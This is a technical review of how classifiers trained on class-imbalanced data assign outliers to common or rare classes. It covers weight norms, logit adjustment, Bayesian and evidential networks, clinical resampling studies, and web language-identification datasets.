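In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that common classes tend to have longer weight vectors. They trained networks on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet whose 1,000 classes have between five and 1,280 images. Accuracy was 65.9% on classes with more than 100 images and 7.7% on classes with fewer than 20. They then kept the features fixed and retrained the last layer, sampling every class equally often. This made the weight vectors almost equal in length, with slightly longer ones for the rarest classes. Accuracy rose to 27.0% on the rarest classes and fell to 61.5% on the common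 ones. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10-LT, an unbalanced set of small photographs in ten classes.

How much a longer weight vector helps a class depends on the number of classes and on the features. Suppose there are two classes with perpendicular weight vectors, the common class's vector is twice as long, and neither feature can be negative. The classifier then picks the common class in 63 of the 90 degrees of possible directions. If the features can take any sign, it picks each class in exactly half of all directions, whatever the vectors' lengths, because the boundary between two classes is a flat surface.

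With many classes, the length of the weight vectors matters again. Suppose 1,000 weight vectors point in unrelated directions and one is 1.5 times as long as the rest. For an input in a random direction, the class with the longer vector gets the highest score about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all the vectors were the same length.

The link between class size and weight length also depends on the training algorithm. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on versions of two image collections in which the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the algorithm Kang and colleagues used, common classes had longer weight vectors. With Adam, another widely used algorithm, length was either unrelated to class frequency or greater for rare classes. The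 two algorithms gave similar average accuracy per class, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal this difference in weight length.

### Where outliers go after training on skewed data

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, counted the classes that networks assign to outliers. They used CIFAR10-LT, with a 100-to-1 ratio between the largest and smallest classes, and three outlier detectors, OE, Energy and PASCL. Each detector scores how likely an input is to belong to any known class. They set each detector's threshold to reject 95% of the outliers, then looked at the classes predicted for the 5% it missed. With all three detectors, the missed outliers went mostly to common classes.

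Longer weight vectors may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues describe training their CIFAR networks with Adam, and Menon and colleagues found that common classes did not have longer weight vectors than rare ones when networks were trained with that algorithm. The way outliers were selected probably explains part of the result. A network trained on skewed data tends to be more confident in common classes, so an outlier is more likely to pass the threshold if the network assigns it to one of them.

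The outliers that the detectors correctly rejected showed no such tilt. Whichever of the ten classes the network predicted, the average probability for that class was between 0.11 and 0.16 with OE and between 0.11 and 0.15 with PASCL. A completely flat output would give each class 0.10. However, networks in this benchmark are also trained to give unrelated images low confidence, so ordinarily trained networks may not produce such flat outputs.

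A theoretical argument also suggests that networks assign outliers to common classes. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that an outlier's features are independent of the known class labels. The features then give no information about which known class to choose, so the class probabilities equal the class frequencies. With frequencies of 99% and 1%, every outlier would get a 99% probability of belonging to the common class.

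This rule is difficult to apply to a trained network because an outlier can have features that the network treats as informative, as with the airplane that a cat-and-dog network classifies with confidence. If the rule held for every outlier, it would also contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, under which confidence tends to one far from the data.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea through outlier detection, without counting predicted classes. GradNorm, an existing detector, scores an input as more likely to be an outlier the closer the network's output is to equal probabilities for all classes. They replaced the equal probabilities with the class frequencies and tested both versions on a selection of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, the original detector also accepted 80.5% of outliers on average over four collections,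 and the modified one accepted 70.1%. For photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the share fell from 72.2% to 43.9%. This suggests that the network's outputs for many outliers lean towards the class frequencies.

Another of their detectors shows that the rule is far from exact. It scores an input by

$$\max_i \left(p_i - \pi_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$ and $\pi_i$ the class frequency. The score is zero if the output equals the class frequencies and positive otherwise. If every outlier's output equalled the frequencies, this detector would be nearly perfect. In a comparison of a random outlier with a random ordinary photograph, the outlier had the lower score only 60.7% of the time, barely better than the 60.0% for plain confidence. In the remaining 39% of pairs, the outlier's output was further from the class frequencies by this measure.

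Jiang and colleagues also write that detectors confuse outliers with rare classes, but they are referring to the detector's scores, not the predicted labels. Members of rare classes get low scores, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts many outliers. For GradNorm and the iNaturalist photographs, a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images also accepted 76% of outliers when those images came from classes with fewer than 20 training examples, and 66% when they came from classes with more than 100. This is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found, because a network can mistake members of rare classes for outliers and still assign the outliers it misses to common classes.

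### How re-balancing can reverse the direction

Re-balancing means resampling the training data, reweighting them or adjusting the scores so that rare classes count for more than their frequency. The method of Menon and colleagues, logit adjustment, subtracts a multiple of the log class frequency from each score and predicts the class with the highest result:

$$f_k(x) - \tau \log \pi_k$$

With $\tau = 1$, this is the same as dividing each class probability by the class frequency and rescaling to sum to one. By Bayes' rule, $P(k \mid x)/\pi_k$ is proportional to $p(x \mid k)$, so the adjusted classifier picks the class under which the input is most probable. If the network's probabilities are right, this choice minimises the balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates.

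The method is justified for members of known classes. For outliers, the result depends on the network's output before the adjustment. The table assumes that the common class makes up 99% of the training data and the rare class 1%.

| Common class, before | Rare class, before | Rare class, after | When an outlier can get this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | It lies far out, where the common class's score rises faster |
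| 99% | 1% | 50% | It gives no information about the class, and the network falls back on the class frequencies |
| 90% | 10% | 92% | It gives no information, and the network has learned the frequencies only partly |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | The network gives unfamiliar inputs equal probabilities |

In the second row, the adjustment works as hoped. The network's 99% reflected only the class frequencies, so removing their effect leaves even odds. Jiang and colleagues assume this case.

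In the last row, the network's output was 50:50, and the adjustment makes it 99% confident in the rare class. An RBF network without constants gives 50:50 outputs far from its training examples, as does a network that has learned to give equal probabilities to unrelated images. An ordinary input can also get a 50:50 output, if its features favour the rare class by 99 to 1 and exactly offset the class frequencies. For that input, 99% correctly reflects how much better the rare class explains it. Logit adjustment treats the outlier and the ordinary input the same because it uses only the network's output.

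With more classes, the probability spreads over several rare ones. Suppose there are ten classes, each smaller than the last by the same factor, and the largest is 100 times the size of the smallest. The largest has 40.3% of the examples and the smallest 0.4%. Dividing a flat output of 10% per class by these frequencies, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%, gives 40.3% to the rarest class and 0.4% to the most common. With OE and PASCL, the outliers that Liu and colleagues' detectors rejected had outputs nearly this flat, so adjusting those outputs afterwards would assign most of these outliers to the rarest classes.

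The reversal can also happen when the output isn't flat. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies a network has effectively learned can differ from those in the training data, and estimates them from the network's predictions instead. In the third row of the table, the network behaves as if the classes were split 90 to 10, so dividing by 99 to 1 overcorrects, and an input without any class information gets 92% for the rare class. Too large a $\tau$ has a similar effect. With $\tau = 2$, even the output of 99 to 1 in the second row becomes 99% for the rare class. Menon and colleagues suggest choosing $\tau$ by how well calibrated the network is on held-out data, which normally contain no outliers.

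Logit adjustment only adds a constant to the log-odds (about 4.6 for class frequencies of 99 to 1), so it makes little difference far from the data, where the classifier still chooses the class whose score rises fastest.

Changing the weights themselves can reverse the direction at any distance. Besides retraining the last layer, Kang and colleagues tried dividing each weight vector by a power of its own length:

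$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|^{\tau}}$$

This changes the slopes. Suppose that in some direction a common class's score rises by 2.0 per unit of distance and a rare class's by 1.4, and that their weight vectors have lengths 1.5 and 1. With $\tau = 1$ the slopes become 1.33 and 1.4, so outliers far out in that direction switch to the rare class. Rescaling doesn't always cause this switch, because it never changes the sign of a score. As Menon and colleagues point out, a rare class with a negative score can't overtake a class with a positive one.

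Reweighting the training examples may have less effect than either method. Menon and colleagues note that it hardly changes the solution when a network can fit every training example perfectly, because there are then no training errors to reweight.

Kang, Menon and their colleagues tested accuracy only on members of known classes, so their results can't show which classes a re-balanced classifier assigns outliers to. Liu and colleagues train their own classifier with a version of logit adjustment, but they don't state whether the three detectors in their count used it. If the detectors did, the count would show that a classifier can still assign most outliers to common classes after re-balancing.

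Jiang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained networks with LDAM, which demands a larger safety margin around rare classes. Replacing equal probabilities with the class frequencies in GradNorm still reduced the share of outliers it accepted from 71.1% to 64.2%. With CMO, which creates additional rare-class images, the share fell from 89.7% to 84.0%. The networks' outputs for outliers therefore probably still leaned towards common classes, although with CMO the same kind of correction made plain confidence slightly worse at detecting outliers.

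### Re-balancing and the uncertainty about a rare class

A heavy tail represents uncertainty about how far a rare class extends. Clifford, Erskine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Confidence Bounds for Classification with Imbalanced Data*, account for the same uncertainty in a trained two-class network. They calculate how far each class might extend beyond its training examples, with an allowance inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. They then shift the boundary towards the common class to leave more room for the rare one.

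The method changes only the constant in the log-odds. In a linear classifier, this moves the boundary, but outliers beyond the common class still go to that class. A predictive classifier also allows for the possibility that the rare class is wider than it looks, so it can assign outliers on the far side of the common class to the rare class.

Resampling can also have opposite effects on the two kinds of classifier. Clifford and colleagues warn that repeating rare examples can make a classifier overconfident around them. In a predictive classifier, repetition also removes the rare class's heavy tail. If we copy each of the five rare examples 100 times, the classifier treats them as 500 independent examples, and both classes have 499 degrees of freedom. The copies have a sample standard deviation of about 0.90, because the sum of squares is now divided by 499 instead of the equivalent of 400.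 Far from the data, the classifier therefore favours the common class by about $10^{24}$ to 1. Outliers move from the rare class to the common one, even though the copies add no information about the rare class.

### What resampling does to ordinary inputs

Medical researchers have measured the effect of re-balancing on inputs from known classes, where they can compare predicted probabilities with outcomes. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, analysed data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 658 of them (20%). They used logistic regression to predict malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths inside it.

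They trained the model on data from 2,695 women and tested it on the other 674. One version used the original training data, and the others used training data resampled to have equal numbers of malignant and benign cases. Undersampling discards benign cases at random, oversampling repeats malignant ones, and SMOTE creates artificial malignant cases between existing ones.

The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant one would have to add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. It was 0.06 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with standard logistic regression after resampling, so the resampled models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of about four. The training data had 518 malignant cases and 2,177 benign ones, so making the classes equal should raise the log-odds by $\log(2177/518)$, or 1.44, which is close to the measured shift. A woman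 with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of about 51%.

Resampling had no benefit that a lower threshold couldn't provide. With or without resampling, the models ranked a random malignant case above a random benign one 79% to 80% of the time. At a threshold of 50%, the model trained without resampling detected only 31% of cancers. Lowering its threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant cases in the training data, gave results similar to those of the resampled models at 50%. The resampled models detected 69% to 75% of cancers and correctly cleared 74% to 78% of benign cases.

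The inflated probabilities would also lead to unnecessary treatment. If doctors referred every woman with a predicted risk above 30%, using the resampled models would do more harm than referring nobody, given the relative harm of unnecessary referrals and missed cases that such a threshold implies.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations with 24 combinations of training size (2,500 or 5,000), number of predictors (3 to 24) and event rate (30%, 10% or 1%). They repeated each 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. At an event rate of 1%, resampling never improved the median ranking performance of the penalised models they reported in detail. The expected shift in the log-odds is also largest there, at 4.6. A patient with a true risk of 1% would get a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 10% would get 92%, the same figures as in the table for logit adjustment.

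These results concern logistic regression. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) examined machine learning models in another simulation study. *Tipping the Balance* compared several families of models on ten clinical datasets totaling over 600,000 patients. Resampling changed ranking performance by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, without systematically improving it. It raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. These are large increases, since predicting 10% for everyone when 10% of patients have the event gives a Brier score of only 0.09.

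Because most of the error is a known shift, one can largely reverse it. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a formula that corrects the predictions of models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, the uncorrected predictions were very poorly calibrated, and the formula generally improved them. Reversing the shift also changes the predictions for outliers. If a balanced network gives even odds to an input without any class information, the corrected prediction would go back to 99% for the common class.

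## What do approximate Bayesian neural networks do with outliers when some classes are rare?

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights instead of using one trained setting. A predictive classifier also averages over unknowns, which gives a rare class a heavier tail. But in a network that models class probabilities directly, uncertainty about the weights makes the log-odds uncertain, and averaging over them moves an outlier's class probabilities towards an even split. With two classes and normally distributed log-odds, this averaging never changes which class is more probable.

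### How averaging shrinks the log-odds

Let $a$ be the log-odds in favour of the rare class, computed by the last layer as $w^\top \phi(x)$. If the weights $w$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $a$ is normal with mean $m = \mu^\top \phi(x)$ and variance $v = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$. The averaged class probability is

$$P(r \mid x) = \int \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, m, v)\, da$$

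This integral has no exact formula. The usual approximation replaces the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-a})$ with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the constant makes the two curves equally steep at zero. $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ is the probability that $\sqrt{8/\pi}\,Z - a$ is negative, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Averaged over $a$, this difference is normal with mean $-m$ and variance $8/\pi + v$, so the integral becomes

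$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{8/\pi + v}}\right) \approx \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where the last step changes back to the logistic curve. This is the probit approximation. It divides the mean log-odds by a number that is at least one, so they shrink but keep their sign.

For the 500-against-5 example, the ideal logistic regression has log-odds of $3x - 4.5 - \log 100$. A Laplace approximation makes such a fitted model Bayesian by placing a normal distribution over its weights, centred on their trained values. The curvature of the training loss determines the distribution's spread. The more sharply the loss rises when a weight changes, the smaller that weight's variance. Each example adds to the curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the rare class, so examples the model is sure about add almost nothing.

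If the 505 examples follow their normal curves, these products add up to only about 2.6. With an almost flat prior, the slope of 3 then has a standard deviation of 0.86. With 500 examples of each class, it would be 0.22. A shortage of rare examples therefore makes the boundary uncertain, which lowers the classifier's confidence in both classes.

The table compares three classifiers for an input at −10.

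| Classifier | Favoured class | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with one fitted line | common | $10^{17}$ to 1 |
| Logistic regression averaged over plausible lines | common | about 7,000 to 1 |
| Predictive classifier with separate variances | rare | $7 \times 10^{13}$ to 1 |

The probit approximation would give odds of about 340 to 1 in the second row. It understates confidence when the evidence is strong, because the logistic curve has heavier tails than the normal curve.

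### A ceiling on confidence

Much farther out, almost every plausible line gives one class a probability near 100%, so the averaged probability of a class is close to the share of lines that do this for that class. In the example, 99.98% of plausible lines slope upwards, so the averaged probability tends to 99.98% for the common class on the left and for the rare class on the right. The approximation also levels off, because $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow in proportion to distance and their ratio approaches a constant, which here corresponds to a probability of 99.6%.

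Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that the same happens in deep two-class networks. A ReLU network is eventually linear along any ray, which is why an ordinary one becomes certain far out. With a normal distribution over the last layer's weights alone, confidence along the ray tends to a limit no higher than

$$\mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

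where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain. A last-layer Laplace approximation is cheap, and one can add it to a network that is already trained. A wider prior on the weights lowers the ceiling, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width by rewarding confidence on held-out images and doubt on random noise.

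They tested the method on pairs of similar image classes, using noise with pixel values multiplied by 100 as outliers. The ordinary networks had a mean confidence of 99–100% on this noise, and the last-layer method reduced it to 51–68%. Mean confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 94–100% to 67–81%.

With ten or more classes, the results varied more. For noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method gave a mean confidence of 17% with a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, but 99.9% with one trained on handwritten digits. A Laplace approximation over all layers reduced the 99.9% to 56%. The theorem covers only two classes, and even then its upper limit on confidence can be close to 100%. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), Laplace approximations can also fit the data badly, and their results can change when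 the same network's parameters are written differently.

With more than two classes, uncertainty about the weights can also favor rare classes. In a softmax network, the curvature for a class's weights comes mostly from inputs to which the network gives that class a middling probability. A rare class has few of these, so its weights should be more uncertain. Suppose ten classes have the same mean score for an outlier, but the rare class's score has three times the standard deviation of the others. If the outlier is so far out that each draw of the weights gives a nearly certain prediction, the rare class has the highest score in about 31% of draws, and each other class in less than 8%. If the common classes have higher mean scores, the extra uncertainty may not be enough to put the rare class ahead. Kristiadi and colleagues' results don't show whether rare classes come out ahead, because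 their experiments used standard image collections without very rare classes and reported confidence, not predicted classes.

### Making the confidence vanish

The ceiling exists because the variance of the score grows only with the square of distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a random function with mean zero to each class's score. The function behaves like a sum of infinitely many ReLU units placed farther and farther from the data, and its variance grows with the cube of distance. The shrunken log-odds then fall in proportion to one over the square root of distance, so every class's probability tends to $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

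This convergence can be slow. If the extra variance in the worked example is $|x|^3/3$, the probit approximation gives the common class a probability of 95% at $x = -10$, 70% at $x = -100$ and 57% at $x = -1{,}000$. The correction gradually removes the classifier's confidence but doesn't change the label, because the common class remains more probable at every distance.

The correction helped most with handwritten digits. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the share of outliers accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.9%, averaged over five outlier collections. For CIFAR-10, it fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the extra variance on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on ordinary images.

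An even split can also cause trouble later, because logit adjustment turns it into high confidence in a rare class.

### Gaussian process classifiers return to their intercept

A Gaussian process classifier puts a probability distribution directly on the score function instead of on a network's weights. A kernel $k(x, x')$ states how strongly the scores at two inputs are related. Stationary kernels depend only on the difference between the inputs, and the usual ones fade to zero with distance. The mean score at a new input has the form

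$$m(x) = m_0 + \sum_i a_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

where $m_0$ is the prior mean, or intercept, and the weights $a_i$ come from the training examples $x_i$. For a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, an example five units away has a kernel value of about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. Far from all the data, the sum therefore vanishes and the score returns to $m_0$, with its full prior variance.

The intercept then determines the class probabilities for an outlier. With $m_0 = 0$, a two-class model gives each class 50%, however rare one of them is. One can also set the intercept to the log-odds of a known class probability, as *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Classification for Constraint-Aware Alloy Design* (2025) does. For a rare class with a base rate of 1%, the log-odds are −4.6. Averaging still pulls the result towards an even split, so with a prior variance of 4, an outlier gets a probability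 of about 4% for the rare class instead of 1%. Matching the base rate exactly requires a lower intercept.

Some researchers regard the return to the intercept as a defect. *Classification of Computer Models with Labelled Outputs* (2020) found many more misclassifications at the edges of the input space with a constant prior mean than with a linear one. *Modelling Numerical Systems with Two Distinct Labelled Output Classes* (2019) also preferred a linear mean, and suggested a quadratic one if a circle separates the classes. Both papers classify the outcomes of computer simulations, where a distant input still has a correct class. A linear mean suits these inputs because it continues the trend in the data. For an outlier from neither class, however, it makes the classifier more confident as the distance from the data grows, as in logistic regression.

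Kristiadi and colleagues also tested deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on the features computed by a network. On the noise multiplied by 2,000, its mean confidence was between 49% and 59% for the three ten-class datasets, where an even split would give 10%. The Gaussian process measures distance between features, and a network can give a very strange input features close to those of its training examples.

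### Counting evidence with Posterior Networks

Other networks output a count of evidence for each class. These counts set the parameters $\alpha_c$ of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, which gives class $c$ a predicted probability of $\alpha_c / \sum_k \alpha_k$. The sum of the parameters acts like the number of examples supporting the prediction, so a low sum means the network has little evidence for it.

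Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, compute the counts from densities. An encoder network reduces the input to a short list of features $z$. For each class, a normalizing flow, which bends a simple distribution into a more complicated one, then gives a density $p(z \mid c)$. With $N_c$ training examples in class $c$, the parameters are

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c)$$

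Without the 1, this formula would be Bayes' rule with class priors taken from the label counts. The 1 is a prior count, and it matters only where the densities are low. Take the predictive densities from the 500-against-5 example. At 0, the common class has a count of about 200 and the rare class has 1.12, so the common class gets 99.4%. At −6, the counts are 1.00001 and 1.00125, so the formula still favors the rare class, but with a probability of 50.03% instead of the 99.6% it gets under plain Bayes' rule.

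A real Posterior Network wouldn't necessarily favour the rare class there. It fits a single density to each class and doesn't average over uncertainty about that density, so a rare class doesn't get a heavier tail just because it has few examples. The factor $N_c$ favours the common class, but farther out, the tails of the fitted densities determine which class gets the higher probability, by a margin that shrinks with distance.

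All this depends on the densities vanishing for outliers. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021), which presents a later version, proves that they do along almost every ray if the encoder is a ReLU network, its output keeps varying independently in every feature, and the density has bounded derivatives. Like the ReLU theorem, this result applies to very distant inputs, not to unusual photographs. The later network uses one density for all classes and a separate layer for the class proportions, so its predictions no longer depend on how the tails of separate class densities compare. The designer's prior sets the default prediction, which could be an even split or the class frequencies.

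Charpentier and colleagues trained the original Posterior Network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. When they left the pixel values between 0 and 255 instead of scaling them to between 0 and 1, the network gave the ten classes nearly equal probabilities. With normally scaled photographs, it separated the house numbers from CIFAR-10 well but not perfectly. On sensor readings from electric motors, with two classes held out as outliers, the area under the precision-recall curve was 89% for the Posterior Network and 51% for an ensemble of ordinary networks.

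### Evidence that doesn't count examples

Most evidential networks output the counts directly, without densities. Nothing then forces the counts to shrink far from the data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, object that the counts don't measure the amount of data even for ordinary inputs. They show that a wide class of training objectives pushes the parameters towards

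$$\alpha_c = 1 + \nu\, P(c \mid x)$$

where $\nu$ is fixed by a setting chosen before training. With $\nu = 100$, an input that clearly belongs to a class has a target of 101 for that class, whether the class has five training examples or 5,000. In their experiments, the reported uncertainty about the model stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although accuracy rose.

Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are better understood as outlier detectors. Their analysis covers the objective used by Posterior Networks, and in their tests the density-based versions had no clear advantage over simpler ones. Training a single network to imitate many networks, each trained on a different part of the data, worked better. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also finds that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty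 faithfully.

The criticism matters for rare classes because some researchers use evidential uncertainty as a sign of scarcity. To help rare classes, *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* (2026) gives more weight to training examples with high evidential uncertainty. This could still work, since the target describes a perfectly trained network and a real network may fall short of it most often on rare classes. However, in *Uncertainty-aware Health Diagnostics via Class-balanced Evidential Deep Learning*, Xia, Dang and colleagues found that wrong predictions for members of rare classes had very low uncertainty on a skewed version of CIFAR-10.

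In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a test for such failures. Among inputs that receive the same distribution over class probabilities, each class's observed frequency should match its mean probability under that distribution. This test is stricter than ordinary calibration, but neither can be used to assess the model's answer for an input that belongs to none of the classes.

### A prior that favours rare classes

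Xia and colleagues change evidential training in two ways. They average the loss within each class before averaging across classes, so every class has equal weight. They also replace the prior count of 1 with a trainable count $\beta_c$. An extra loss term pushes $\beta_c$ towards $N/N_c$, the inverse of the class's share of the data. For a class with 1% of the examples, this target is 100.

The second change also affects outliers, though the paper doesn't discuss this. If an input produces no evidence, the classifier's prediction is the prior. With prior counts equal to the inverse shares, the 500-against-5 classifier would give such an input a 99% probability of belonging to the rare class. This preference for the rare class comes from the designer's prior and doesn't require a heavy tail.

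The researchers tested their method on lung sounds in four classes, images of skin lesions in seven and heartbeats in five. Their near outliers were similar recordings or images collected in another way. Their far outliers were everyday sounds, CIFAR-10 photographs and fetal heartbeats. The table compares a plain evidential network with the class-balanced one. Recall is the share of each class that the network identified, averaged over classes. The outlier columns show the chance that a random outlier has a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary input. The third column is calculated from the class shares, assuming that the prior settles exactly at its target.

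| Data | Rarest class's share | Its probability with no evidence | Recall, plain and balanced | Near outliers, plain and balanced | Far outliers, plain and balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sounds | 7.3% | 51% | 27%, 42% | 66%, 73% | 73%, 79% |
| Skin lesions | 1.1% | 39% | 60%, 76% | 69%, 75% | 80%, 97% |
| Heartbeats | 0.5% | 71% | 39%, 78% | 79%, 92% | 89%, 97% |

The class-balanced network did better on every measure in the table. The gain in recall on heartbeats is less certain than it looks, because a test set of 500 should contain only two or three members of the rarest class. One more correct answer among them would raise the average recall by seven to ten percentage points. Much of the improvement came from re-balancing the loss. Recall on heartbeats was 42% without re-balancing, 69% with the balanced loss and a uniform prior, and 76% when the prior was instead fixed at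 the inverse shares.

Xia and colleagues suggest refusing a diagnosis when the uncertainty is very high, which would make a rejected outlier's label harmless. But the uncertainty score ranks a far outlier above an ordinary lung recording only 79% of the time, so many outliers will still receive a diagnosis. The results don't show which diagnoses those outliers received.

### Which class did the outliers get?

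Recent tests have examined rare classes and outliers, but seldom which class a network assigns to an outlier. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, compared Bayesian networks, ensembles of ten networks, and dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off. One task was to predict which of three proteins bind to a piece of RNA, and another was to assign bone marrow cells to four types. They trained on both balanced and unbalanced data, and also applied the RNA models to eight coronavirus genomes that have no binding labels.

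The Bayesian networks' uncertainty responded most consistently to imbalance and to unfamiliar data. Dropout did as well on the RNA data but was uncertain about every cell in the other task, so its score is of little use for finding outliers there. These comparisons of uncertainty scores don't establish whether the networks favoured rare or common classes on unfamiliar sequences.

Other papers study outliers and unbalanced data separately. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) tests a new method on outliers and leaves unbalanced data to future work. *Bi-level Meta-Policy Control for Dynamic Uncertainty Calibration in Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) includes a test on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 airplanes and 50 trucks. *Trusted Multi-view Learning for Long-tailed Classification* (2025) describes the usual design for such experiments,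 in which the training set is unbalanced and the test set is balanced. Both sets have the same classes, so the test set contains no outliers.

The main outlier results from Kristiadi, Charpentier, Shen, Xia and their colleagues are confidence levels or rejection scores, not counts of predicted classes like the one Liu and colleagues made for outlier detectors. The nearly flat outputs of the Posterior Network come closest, because they show that no class received a high probability, but CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size. A good rejection score also doesn't show which class an outlier would be assigned to. In the worked example at −6, the two counts add up to 2.001, barely above the prior total of 2. A threshold on the total would easily reject the input, but if the system had to give a label, it would still choose the rare class.

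## What do language identification systems do with text in no known language?

Language identification systems label text by language, and developers of language models and translation systems use them to sort web pages into a separate dataset for each language. The world has over 7,000 languages, and much of the web is program code, web addresses or garbled characters, but a system with classes for only 200 languages must assign every piece of text to one of them. Anyone can open the dataset for a rare language and see what text the system put there. These datasets are the clearest evidence from real use that outliers can accumulate in rare classes, although they don't show that a shortage of training examples is the cause.

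### A web crawl in 224 languages

*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's attempt to collect web text in a thousand languages. The classifier was a small neural network that counted n-grams (short sequences of characters). A version with 224 languages had a median F1 score of 96.8% on held-out text. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of texts with a given label that are in that language. The researchers ran this version on about 100 billion web documents and kept only sentences whose label matched the most common label in their document.

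Most of the resulting datasets were unusable. Badly encoded PDFs made up 90.8% of the text labelled as Varhadi, a language of central India. Web addresses appeared in 44.5% of the text labelled as Fula, a West African language. The text labelled as Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, included garbled JavaScript. Fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, judged samples of the text labelled as each of 17 languages. For the median language, only 5.5% of the sentences were correctly labelled.

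The researchers tried two remedies. One was a wordlist filter, which discards a sentence if fewer than 20% of its words are on a list of known words in the language. The other was a larger network that also learned from the noisy web text. The table shows the share of sentences in the right language for seven of the 17 languages.

| Language | Main intruder | No filter | Wordlist | Larger network |
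|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | Garbled text from old fonts | 2% | 86% | 95% |
| Oromo | English text about essays | 5% | 78% | 33% |
| Zhuang | German with invisible hyphens | 1% | 59% | 15% |
| Bhojpuri | Hindi | 4% | 3% | 83% |
| Swiss German | German | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | Portuguese and Papiamento | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Divehi | None (it has its own script) | 99% | 99% | 99% |

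The wordlist works well when the mislabeled text is garbled or in an unrelated language. It fails for Bhojpuri and Swiss German because the mislabeled text is in closely related languages that share many of their words. The classifier therefore makes at least two kinds of mistake, and only the first, mislabeling garbled or unrelated text, resembles the outlier problem. Across the 17 languages, larger unfiltered datasets tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of size), while similarity to a major language made little difference (−0.16). This is weak evidence because there are so few languages, but it suggests that much of the contamination came from the volume of noise.

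Later projects kept this kind of filter. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) notes that FineWeb2, a large multilingual web dataset, also checks the words in a document after classification. In its view, such filters limit the damage but don't solve the underlying problem.

### Ligurian as a "trash bin"

More recent systems still have the problem. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) present a dataset of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in almost 200 languages. They sorted it by language with OpenLID-v2, an open classifier, and asked speakers of 23 languages to inspect an average of 348 documents each. For most of these languages, at most a few percent of the documents were in the wrong language. The main exceptions were Asturian, with 19–31%, and Bosnian, with 66–75%.

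Most of the "Bosnian" documents were Serbian. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script, but OpenLID-v2 had a class only for the Cyrillic version, so it assigned Latin-script Serbian to a closely related language. Most of the 23 languages have plenty of text, so the inspection provides little evidence about the rarest classes.

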